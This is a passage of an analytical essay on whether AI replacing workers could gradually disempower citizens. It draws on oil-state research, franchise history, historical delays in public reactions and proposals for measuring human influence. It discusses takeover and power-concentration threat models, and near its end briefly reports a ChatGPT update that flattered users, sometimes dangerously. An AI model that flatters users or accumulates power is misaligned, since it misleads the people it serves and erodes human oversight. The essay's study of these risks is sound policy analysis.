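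There is less evidence that oil destroys democracies. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) studied rises in the price of a country's main export, which few governments can control. These windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on the most secure dictatorships, but less secure dictatorships became more repressive. In Kazakhstan, for example, the president brought in strict new rules for political parties in 2002, after the oil price had doubled over three years. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year.

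### How similar is AI to oil?

A state that taxes private AI companies isn't quite a rentier state. Ross counted taxes on company profits as ordinary taxes, which are associated with more democracy in his data. Andersen and Ross's results likewise suggest that the danger comes when the government itself controls the money. If AI profits stayed in private hands, the government would still depend on taxpayers, but a handful of companies would pay most of the tax. If representation follows taxation, those companies would be the ones represented. The oil studies provide little evidence about how voters would fare in that situation.

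The comparison may be too optimistic in another respect. Oil money replaces taxes, but an oil-rich government still needs teachers, clerks and soldiers, even if it hires some of them from abroad. AI could replace many of these workers as well as the taxes. So even if democracies cope well with oil money, they might cope badly with AI.

### What Norway's order of events implies

Norway began producing oil in 1973 and remained a stable democracy. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) credits this largely to what the country already had, including a long democratic tradition, an efficient civil service and a strong labour movement. Many groups could block any one of them from grabbing the oil money. A VoxEU article also singles out Norway's long history of democracy before oil as what separates it from countries such as Nigeria and Iran.

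Wealth may have helped too. In Ross's model, $10 billion a year of new oil exports lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. The rich democracies adopting AI now are more like Norway than Nigeria. Their voters can make rules about who gets the profits from AI while most voters still have jobs and before the companies have larger profits to defend.

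But Norway still needed its people to work. Mehlum and colleagues report that the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, mainly because many more women took jobs. A Norwegian government that ignored its citizens would have faced strikes by nurses, teachers and oil workers. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can handle a huge new source of income, but it doesn't show what happens when most voters have no work to withhold.

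### Why did elites share the vote?

If elites gave ordinary people the vote only out of fear, AI could remove the reason for sharing power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear of revolution led elites in nineteenth-century Europe to extend the vote. They argue that the threat was real at times, but elites couldn't end it by promising money to the poor, because everyone knew they might break the promise once the danger had passed.

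Suppose a revolution would be worth 100 to the poor over the next twenty years, after costs. The elite could promise to pay them 10 a year instead, or 200 in total. But the poor are organised enough to threaten a revolution in only four of those years, and they expect the elite to pay only then. The promise is therefore worth 40 to them, and they revolt. If they have the vote, they can make the government pay every year, which is worth up to 200, so they have no reason to revolt.

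Now suppose AI surveillance makes revolt so dangerous that it is worth only 30. The elite's unreliable promise, worth 40, is then enough to keep the peace, so the elite doesn't need to share the vote. If revolt becomes hopeless, it doesn't even need to make the promise.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that most of the elite wanted a wider vote for its own benefit. Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A politician can build drains worth £15 to each voter, or give 51 voters about £20 each for their support. The favours win the election, although they are worth only £10 to the average voter. If the vote is extended to 1,000 people, the same money buys 501 of them favours worth only about £2 each, so the politician who promises drains wins. The original 100 voters each get £15 for certain instead of a roughly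 even chance of £20.

British history gives each side some support. Riots came before the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent the need for revolution. But the act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher. Lizzeri and Persico emphasise that British cities also badly needed clean water and sewers.

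Their account is more reassuring about AI because an elite that doesn't need workers may still want a government that provides good public services. That motive could disappear if the elite could buy its own clean water, medical care and security from automated companies.

Both theories explain how people got the vote. Taking it away from a whole population is different, because voters will use their votes to keep it. But if governments have less to fear from unrest, citizens may find it much harder to win anything new, such as a legal right to have a human decide their case.

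### The power of retired people

Retired people are the best reason to doubt that political influence depends on work. They can't strike, and few could fight in a war, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions.

In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell describes how Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older Americans more active in politics. As the programme grew, it gave them a secure income, time for politics and a shared benefit to defend, and organisations such as AARP helped to mobilise them. Rich Americans usually take part in politics more than poor ones, but poorer retirees were more active than richer ones in defending Social Security because they depended on it more. In 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees, the Senate voted 96 to 0 within days for a resolution against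 such treatment.

So depending on the state for money can make people more powerful. If AI left most people living on a public income, they would be a much larger group than retirees, with even more free time and just as strong a reason to defend their payments.

However, retirees also rely on the votes of workers, who pay for their pensions. Most workers expect to retire one day, and without pensions they would have to support their parents. Americans on cash welfare could vote too, but they were fewer, poorer and less organised, and most other voters never expected to join them. In 1996 Congress ended their legal entitlement to federal cash assistance.

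A public income for nearly everyone would resemble Social Security more than welfare in how many people received it, but different people would pay for it. Pension money comes mostly from voters who expect to receive a pension later. The owners of AI companies, who would pay for the public income, would never expect to need it, and the government might depend on their companies more than on voters.

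Votes and good organisation would probably protect people's incomes for a long time, even if most people no longer worked. But no country has tested this, because every democracy has had a large working population. Retirees are much better at defending a particular benefit than at steering a government. A population with the same kind of power could stay comfortable while having little say over anything else, which is relative disempowerment.

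### A few people in charge, or nobody?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil comparison to AI in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI earns most of the money, companies and governments will have little reason to invest in ordinary people's education and health. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then automate increasingly senior jobs until only a few people at the top remain. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but incentives alone don't determine what governments do. If oil is a good guide, the curse would mostly help existing dictatorships survive. Drago and Laine's worry about democracies therefore depends heavily on AI's ability to replace workers, since oil can replace only the taxes they pay.

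The essays describe most people losing power, but someone would still own the AI. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that its income would go to those owners, and that governments could tax any wealth that AI systems somehow acquired for themselves. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and companies would let competition take away their power. They could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other.

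Davidson guesses that if researchers learn to make AI do what people intend, a future in which everyone loses power is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. The figure is rough, but the reasoning behind it is fairly strong, since "everyone" includes people such as presidents, who have much more to lose than clerks do and are much more able to prevent the loss.

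An ordinary voter might not be able to tell these futures apart. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described one version in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She doesn't expect the United States to take away the vote. In her scenario, parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, so the candidates approve of what those companies do. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous payments wins. Voters happily accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

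Suppose the small group has also stopped making decisions itself and approves whatever its AI systems recommend. The voter sees the same candidates, receives the same payment and still can't find out why the government does what it does. To notice the change, she would need to know whether anyone at the top could overrule the AI, and those people would have good reasons to claim they could.

If the public tried to regain influence, it would still matter whether a few powerful people were in charge or nobody was. Powerful people can be embarrassed, divided or prosecuted, and a campaign against named billionaires is easier to organise than one against a process. But such people might also deliberately defend their position. If nobody were in charge, there might be no deliberate resistance, but the public also couldn't solve the problem by making someone give up power.

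### Rival states and autocracies

Voters can choose only their own government, while AI companies and rival states operate outside its control. Suppose two neighbouring countries start with equal economies. One keeps human officials in charge and grows by 2% a year, while the other automates and grows by 3%. After thirty years, the first country's economy is about a quarter smaller than its neighbour's. Voters in both countries might prefer to keep human officials if they were sure the other would do the same, but neither electorate can vote in the other's elections. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence.

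Companies can also play governments off against each other. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites an adviser to the European Commission who notes that large companies move easily across borders, while many small agencies with limited territory have to enforce the law. Governments also buy surveillance systems from some of the same companies, so they have their own reasons to keep the details from the public. But governments do have some power over companies, because a data centre is hard to move once it's built, and few companies would want to leave a market as large as the European Union over a rule about human oversight.

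In autocracies, public opinion influences policy mainly through rulers' fear of unrest. In late November 2022, protests against strict COVID-19 rules spread across Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of the rules within a few weeks. The protests may not have been decisive, because the rules were also damaging the economy and failing to contain the virus. But an autocrat who can detect protests before they spread, and needs fewer human police officers to stop them, has less reason to make concessions like this.

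That would affect people in democracies too. Autocrats with little to fear from unemployed citizens could replace workers as quickly as the technology allowed. Democratic governments would then have to choose between falling behind and automating faster than their voters wanted.

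## Could a public reaction come in time?

A public that wants to slow the replacement of human work has to act while governments still need its taxes, labour and cooperation. Nobody knows how long a full reaction to AI would take, but the dates of earlier public reactions to other slow harms and powerful new industries are known. In the five cases below, at least 18 years passed between the first credible warning and a measurable effect.

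### How long did past reactions take?

| Case | First credible warning | Broad public concern | First binding law | Measurable effect | Warning to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Mid-1970s, then faded | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 (treaty) | About 2000 | 26 years |
| Smoking in the US | 1954 | 1957–1964 | 1965 | After 1972 | 18 years |
| US railways | 1869 | Early 1870s | 1871 (Illinois), 1887 (national) | 1906 | 37 years |
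| US trusts | 1881 | 1888 | 1890 | 1904 | 23 years |
| Climate change | 1979 | Late 1980s | 1990 (Finland's carbon tax) | No lasting fall in global emissions by the mid-2020s | Over 45 years |

These dates involve some judgement. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* traces political concern about ozone to an American dispute over supersonic airliners in the early 1970s, before the 1974 warning in the table. Doctors also suspected that cigarettes were harmful decades before 1954. Choosing different dates would change the totals by years, but all of these reactions would still be slow.

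**Ozone.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The US Congress held hearings that year, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1987, 13 years after the warning, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production worldwide. Much of the delay since then has been because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO, the United Nations weather agency, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, but not until about 2066 over the Antarctic.

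The treaty came fairly quickly mainly because the companies that made CFCs had something else to sell. As Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* explains, DuPont had a quarter of the world market. It identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Congress started with the uses that already had substitutes and left the harder ones for later. The threat of regulation gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, which then made regulation cheaper.

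Dialogue Earth argues that public opinion mattered little to the ozone treaty. In a poll taken a few months after the United States signed it, ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans were seriously concerned about it. The issue had faded from public consciousness by the early 1980s, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. So the best-known example of a quick response may also be the one that depended least on the public. This probably understates the public's role in the 1970s. Although it only required buying a different deodorant, many people gave up CFC spray cans in response to the warning, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026).

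Even this response began long after the damage did. Guan and colleagues used climate models to estimate that today's satellites could have detected human-caused ozone loss as early as 1957. That early loss came mostly from an industrial solvent. It would have been detectable only in the upper atmosphere, because natural variation in the total amount of ozone overhead during the 1950s was at least twice as large as the loss. Similarly, total employment figures could hide a loss of human work that is already large in a few occupations.

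Scientists considered the link between smoking and lung cancer proven by 1954, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. In 1957, 77% of Americans told Gallup they had read or heard of a new report on the subject, but belief spread more slowly. Blizzard, in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, reports that 41% of Americans thought smoking caused lung cancer in 1954, 50% in 1957, 64% in 1969 and 70% in 1972. The share who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% over those years, then fell to 28% by 1989. Gallup now puts it at 11%.

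The US government was slow to act on smoking even when a majority wanted it to. Marshall (2014), in *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, cites a tobacco industry survey in which Americans favoured warning labels by 65% to 22%. The industry conducted it the day before the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, published a landmark report on smoking in January 1964. Congress required a label the following year, but the wording was mild and the law stopped states from demanding a stronger one. The journalist Elizabeth Drew called the law a quiet victory for the cigarette lobby.

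Marshall compared 59 proposed federal restrictions on tobacco with national polls. A restriction had a 56% chance of happening with majority support and a 19% chance without it. Support above 80% was no more effective than a smaller majority. Federal agencies backed restrictions in 86% of the cases they handled, courts in 63% and Congress in 50%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 59 decisions, but they suggest that people who want quick action may do better with a regulator or a lawsuit than with a new law.

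Tobacco took longer than spray cans because nearly half of adults smoked, many of them were addicted, and cigarette companies had no harmless product to sell instead. Farmers also depended on the crop, and their representatives chaired important committees in Congress.

AI is like CFCs in that a few companies make the most advanced products, but in most other ways it is closer to tobacco. Many people use it daily and would miss it, and a growing number of businesses depend on it. It also has no obvious cheap substitute. Software that helps a caseworker decide, instead of deciding for her, would preserve some human influence, but the agency would still have to pay the caseworker.

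**Railways and trusts.** These American cases are closer to gradual disempowerment because people feared a loss of political power as well as high prices. In 1869 the writer Charles Francis Adams Jr. warned that railway corporations were bringing state governments under their control. Farmers organised, and Illinois began regulating railways in 1871. Congress created a national regulator in 1887, but the Supreme Court ruled ten years later that the regulator had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power only in 1906.

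Trusts, which combined competing companies under one management, followed a similar path. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd published an exposé of Standard Oil in 1881, both main parties condemned trusts in 1888, and Congress banned them in 1890. The government lost its Supreme Court case against the sugar trust in 1895. It later won some price-fixing cases, but it didn't break up a giant combination until 1904, when the Court ruled against one that controlled competing railways. In both cases, the law took 14 to 19 years to have much effect on the largest companies.

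**Climate change.** A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences gave a good estimate of future warming in 1979, and by 1989 about six in ten Americans told Gallup they worried about it a great deal or a fair amount. Some countries have since cut their emissions substantially. Britain's have fallen by about half since 1990, partly because its power stations stopped burning coal. But global emissions were still reaching record highs in the mid-2020s, because countries that cut emissions can't make others do the same.

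### A decline that nobody reversed

All five of these publics eventually got some response, but they are a misleading sample because people write histories of the problems that governments acted on. The decline of American labour unions, by contrast, is a slow change that the public never reversed.

About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, but the share fell to a fifth by 1983 and about a tenth by 2024. Most Americans approved of unions for nearly all of that time. In Gallup's polls, approval was 75% in 1957 and 70% in 2024, and it fell below half only in 2009. In 2024, Pew found that 54% thought the decline in membership had been bad for the country.

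Unions' allies in Congress tried several times to make it easier for workers to organise. In 1978 a bill had majority support in the Senate but fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to end a filibuster. Later attempts also stalled in the Senate. As unions lost members, they had less money and fewer votes to offer the politicians who might have helped them.

The decline of unions is probably the closest of the historical cases to a gradual loss of human influence. Workers were losing leverage, the decline had many causes, including foreign competition, the growth of service jobs and employers' resistance, and no single year stood out as a crisis. Approving of unions isn't the same as wanting to join one, and few voters changed their vote because of the decline. The case shows that a public can watch a slow loss for seventy years, mostly regret it, and not stop it, though a public that cared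 more might have done better.

### Adding up the delays

A simple sum shows how these delays might compare with the time available. The clock starts when employers and public agencies begin replacing people with AI on a large scale. N is the number of years until most people notice and connect the change with AI, C the further years until they care enough to change their votes, L the years it then takes to pass a binding law, and E the years until the law changes what employers and agencies do. If T is the time until citizens have lost most of their leverage, the reaction comes in time when:

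N + C + L + E < T

Nobody has measured T. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a society in which governments keep neglecting slow problems to deal with visible crises. In the simulation, the loss of human influence becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for slow problems. Sahoo chose the equations and values that produce these figures, so they mainly show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

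The numbers below are also invented for illustration:

| Years | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| To notice (N) | 10 | 3 |
| To care (C) | 8 | 3 |
| To legislate (L) | 6 | 4 |
| To take effect (E) | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 14 |
| Time available (T) | 40 | 12 |
| Result | 10 years to spare | 2 years late |

People notice their loss of influence much sooner in the fast scenario because rapid change is more noticeable. Lawmaking speeds up less, since elections come on fixed dates and companies can still challenge laws in court.

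So far a year saved at one stage is worth the same as a year saved at any other. But leverage shrinks throughout, so a public that starts pushing later has less to push with. One way to include this is to make legislating slower as leverage falls:

L = L₀ ÷ (1 − (N + C) ÷ T)

L₀ is how long the law would take if the public still had all its leverage. In the slow scenario people start pushing after 18 of the 40 years, with 55% of their leverage left, so a law that would have taken six years takes almost eleven. In the fast scenario they have half their leverage left, and four years become eight. The next table shows the new totals, and what happens if the public halves one delay and leaves the others alone:

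| Delay halved | Slow scenario, total years | Fast scenario, total years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| Noticing | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| Caring | 29.2 | 14.9 |
| Legislating | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| Taking effect | 31.9 | 16.0 |
| *Time available* | *40* | *12* |

In the slow scenario, noticing sooner helps most, because noticing takes the longest and the other steps can't start until it happens. In the fast scenario, passing the law faster helps most, but no single improvement is enough. Halving both the time to notice and the time to legislate brings the total down to 11.7 years, just within the 12 available.

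The sum could be too pessimistic. Governments sometimes act before most people care, as they did on ozone and some American states did on AI. And if voting alone were enough to control a government, citizens would never lose most of their leverage and T would have no limit. The sum could also be too optimistic, because one law would hardly be enough, and the public would have less leverage when it demanded the next one.

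### Can people wait until the problem is clearer?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that researchers can put off most work on gradual disempowerment and concentrate first on sudden risks, such as an AI takeover or a coup. By the time a sudden risk is apparent, he says, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will be fighting back. He expects gradual disempowerment to be visible as it happens. People would understand it much better once it had started, and they would have powerful AI to help them respond. He adds that if everyone stood to lose everything, they would all have an enormous incentive to solve the problem.

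A public reaction can come in time only if people's understanding grows faster than their leverage shrinks, and if a lack of understanding was what held them back. The historical cases give little support to the second condition. The evidence on smoking was good 18 years before Americans began to smoke less, and the evidence on climate change has become far stronger since 1979 without a matching response. The science on ozone became less certain in the early 1980s, when a National Academy of Sciences report suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought. Governments still agreed a treaty five years later, after the cost of acting had changed.

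AI might well shorten the first delay. A citizens' group could use it to check thousands of an agency's decisions and find that no official had overruled the software in a year. But a co-author of the original paper, in a discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, argues that even AI representatives fully loyal to each person won't necessarily solve collective-action problems in people's favour. Suppose every company has an honest AI adviser. Each adviser could explain that replacing workers will harm the public in the long run, but still recommend it because competitors will do it. Honest advice helps such companies only if they can also make a deal and check that the others are keeping it.

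Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines a world of about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, where hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to coordinate. In this world, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and treat warnings as attacks on their status. None of the powerful expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to stop. He found this case more convincing than he had expected but still thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely. Incentives matter for ordinary voters too. Davidson claims that everyone would try hard to fix absolute disempowerment, but a comfortable public that was losing only its influence would have much less reason to hurry.

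The complaint in Kulveit's *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* applies to Davidson, though the essay isn't a reply to him. It takes its idea of a shell game from an argument about technical AI safety, where people who propose a safety strategy tend to assume that some other part of the system will do the hard work. Kulveit sees the same habit in people who defend one institution by pointing to another. Timing makes the habit more dangerous, because the institutions may all be waiting for one another during the same years. A finance ministry might put off reforming taxes because it expects voters to demand a fair share of AI profits. Voters might relax because they expect the courts to protect them, while the courts wait for the legislature to write a clear law.

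*Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience partly to having many separate parts that fail for different reasons. Waiting is fairly safe if that remains true, but not if courts, legislatures and unions all weaken because people's work matters less. The decline of unions partly supports Kulveit, since their losses made it harder to win the laws that might have stopped further losses. The trusts are evidence for the other side, since Congress, presidents and eventually the Supreme Court restrained them despite their enormous wealth and early success in court. But the trusts' owners needed workers, and the politicians who opposed the trusts needed the votes and taxes of people with jobs.

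Davidson's side therefore has to name an institution that would still work late in the process and explain why. Kulveit's side has to show that institutions weaken together, and too quickly for a strong one to rescue the others. Neither side has been able to do this with evidence so far.

### Could the reaction come before the harm?

Jedlička, whose paper came out in August 2026, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate conflict. He objects that they describe positive feedback, in which each loss of influence causes further losses, but leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes resistance that slows it. For example, workers strike, parties form to oppose the change, and people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to get it back.

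He gives past and recent examples of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

People can also react to something that hasn't happened yet. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause what he calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that comes from anticipating a technological breakthrough and is strong enough to change how AI develops. A prediction that AI will take over could then turn out false because it led people to prevent the takeover.

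In the timing sum, N is negative for people who act on a warning, because they notice the problem before the clock starts. If they notice it a year before the clock starts in the fast scenario (N = −1 instead of 3), the total falls from 18 years to 10.8 and the reaction comes in time. The votes against data centres in 2026, when most people still had jobs, suggest that an early reaction is possible, though many of those voters had more ordinary complaints, such as noise.

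Showing that there will be conflict is much easier than showing that it will work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also warns that a government that suppresses an uprising may come out stronger, delaying change for decades. The public might also be divided. He imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI, facing a movement of people whom AI has pushed aside. Some people may also grow so attached to AI companions that they defend them.

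Duvenaud compares gradual disempowerment to the decline of the British monarchy. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he challenged Parliament again. Later kings gave up most of their remaining powers more peacefully, partly because they had seen what happened to the French royal family. This history supports Jedlička's view that a long loss of power is rarely smooth. The outcome is less encouraging, because the kings lost their power even though they noticed the threat and resisted with armies.

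Jedlička acknowledges that the timing of upheavals is very hard to predict, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that people survived. Societies have often corrected themselves, but that doesn't guarantee they will do so again when they face something more intelligent than they are. His account is reassuring only if resistance arrives while people still have leverage and changes what governments and companies do.

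### When it becomes too expensive to go back

Even a large majority can form too late to change something if the country has come to depend on it. This is lock-in, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse after people have built other things around it. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a classic case. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges. Once most tracks, engines and wagons fitted one gauge, switching to another would have meant replacing nearly everything.

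Suppose a benefits agency hands its decisions to AI. In the first year, going back would cost each taxpayer £5, because most of the old staff are still available. The cost rises by £5 a year as they retire, the agency gives up its offices, and other services connect their systems to the software. If most people would pay up to £30 to have humans decide again, the public has six years to act. By year nine, when going back would cost £45 each, polls would still find that most people wanted human decisions, but most of those people would vote against paying for them.

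Lost knowledge could be harder to replace than money. Sahoo describes a hypothetical cascade in which governments keep moving their analysts from long-term work to the latest emergency until nobody is left who can do the long-term work. An agency that then wanted its independence back would have to train experts before it could plan the change. The general problem isn't new. Jedlička notes that the long-term harm from fossil fuels and combustion engines became clear only after societies were deeply dependent on them.

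Dependence also gives some voters and companies a reason to defend it. By the Second World War, American tobacco farmers had government price supports and draft exemptions, and the army gave soldiers cigarettes. Even so, smoking eventually fell from nearly half of adults to about a tenth, so a habit that seems permanent can be reversed over a few decades. But smokers could quit one at a time, and voters never lost the power to restrict tobacco. A public that depended on AI to run its government might not be able to go without it even for a week.

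Lock-in might also be less complete worldwide than in any one country. Jedlička expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. If some countries kept human officials for longer, others could learn from them how to return to human administration, or hire some of those officials to help. This would work only if the slower countries could withstand the pressure to catch up.

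### Acting early against the wrong target

An early reaction can fail too. Long before the evidence on lung cancer, religious and civic campaigners attacked cigarettes on grounds of morality, health and harm to the young. By the early 1900s, as Marshall describes, fifteen American states had banned their manufacture or their sale to adults. Then soldiers took up cigarettes in the First World War, smoking became popular, and by the late 1920s the last state had repealed its ban. The campaigners were right that cigarettes were harmful, but they didn't yet have the evidence or the public support to keep the laws in place.

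The campaign against trusts also had an unintended effect on smoking. When the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of the tobacco trust in 1911, the new companies competed with heavy advertising and brands such as Camel and Lucky Strike, which helped to spread cigarettes. A campaign against the power of AI companies could go wrong in a similar way. Breaking up the largest ones might reduce each one's political influence but leave more companies competing to sell software that replaces workers.

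False alarms seem to be less common than critics of regulation claim, although the evidence is disputed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examines 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, meaning that governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. According to Irish Environment, the agency found only four real false alarms: an expected swine flu epidemic in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In about 30 of the others, scientific evidence showed that the risk was real. But Cambridge Network published a criticism of the agency's method, which counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had already regulated the risk and scientists were highly confident that it was low. This excluded unnecessary scares that were still in dispute.

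A false alarm can make people distrust later warnings. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. The episode damaged trust in later health warnings. If people restrict AI because they expect mass unemployment within two years and it doesn't happen, they may be slower to believe a better-supported warning about losing influence.

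Reacting too early is still usually easier to correct than reacting too late. The states that banned cigarettes had all repealed their bans within about thirty years, and each repeal took one vote in a legislature. If the public waited until it was certain about AI, there might be no experienced officials left, and the government might have little reason to care how people voted.

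## What would make a timely reaction more likely?

A public reaction would be quicker if parts of it were in place before most voters cared. Statisticians could start measuring human influence now, and legislatures could pass rules that take effect only if the figures get worse. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on AI, so most of the evidence comes from fields such as pollution, vaccines and unemployment insurance.

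### Measuring human influence

People get used to slow change partly because they compare the present with only the last few years. Published figures let them compare it with earlier years too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share as a separate category, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make. For politics, they suggest measuring how much courts and security forces rely on AI and how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

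According to *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), there was still no widely accepted measure in April 2026 of how far people were losing control of decisions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose two officials and an AI system decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any two can settle a case, so every winning pair includes a human. The agency then replaces one official with a second copy of the same system. If the copies always agree, they settle every case. A headcount would show that a third of the panel is human, but the remaining official has no influence.

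Some narrower indicators already exist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people are handing over their own judgement, for example by using an assistant's script for a personal decision, apparently word for word. The potential for this kind of disempowerment rose over time in user feedback data, though the cause is uncertain. But people could think for themselves in every conversation and still have no influence over a benefits agency. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index that scores countries on the risks AI poses to democracy. The index leaves out any indicator for which a country has no data, so a government might improve its score by no longer publishing its worst figures.

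Publishing figures can change behaviour. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The reporting law didn't require cuts, but reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. Some of the largest reductions, however, came from changes in how factories counted their waste.

### How labour's share of income could mislead

Labour's share of income has a longer history than any other proposed indicator. In the United States it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Commerce Department's figure for the following quarter was 49.6%.

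The last two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean workers lost three percentage points in three months. The Bureau's measure covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy but includes only employees' pay and benefits. econjared explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that it is often unclear whether a business owner's income is wages or profit.

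A law tied to labour's share could also take effect for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bureau's measure has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so a law with a threshold of 57% would have taken effect years before ChatGPT. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the productivity gains behind recent record profit margins largely predate the AI boom (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

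Even the long decline in labour's share may be a matter of accounting. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2016) found in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* that, in accounting terms, the decision to count software and other intellectual property as capital explains the entire decline. Suppose a firm sells £100 of goods and pays its workers £60, including £10 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Labour's share is 60%. If statisticians start counting the software as a £10 investment produced by the firm, its output rises to £110 and labour's share falls to about 55%, though nobody's pay has changed.

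Labour's share of income can also stay the same while most workers lose income. If a company replaces ten clerks earning £30,000 each with one AI engineer earning £300,000, its total pay is unchanged.

The share of official decisions made without human review is more relevant to gradual disempowerment, but it is easier to manipulate. An official who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, yet the agency can still report that humans review everything. Auditors could get a better measure by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and publishing how many the officials catch.

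### Reports from the people affected

Indicators cover only what someone has thought to measure. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience, and whoever runs the scheme looks for patterns across the reports. They know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

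Two American schemes show why it matters how reports are handled. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in its database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted. The vaccine-reporting system instead checks whether a side effect is reported unusually often. When doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccinations, analysis of the system's reports helped show that the added risk was limited to younger men.

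Combining reports can also help people organise. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, many of whom already suspected they were underpaid. Dai and colleagues report that the resulting statistics helped the drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

Social media is a poor substitute because it favours problems that make good posts. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, sometimes dangerously. People shared so many examples that OpenAI reversed the update in about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, but these reports brought no comparable response. That problem was probably harder to fix, but it also affected fewer people and was much less entertaining to share.

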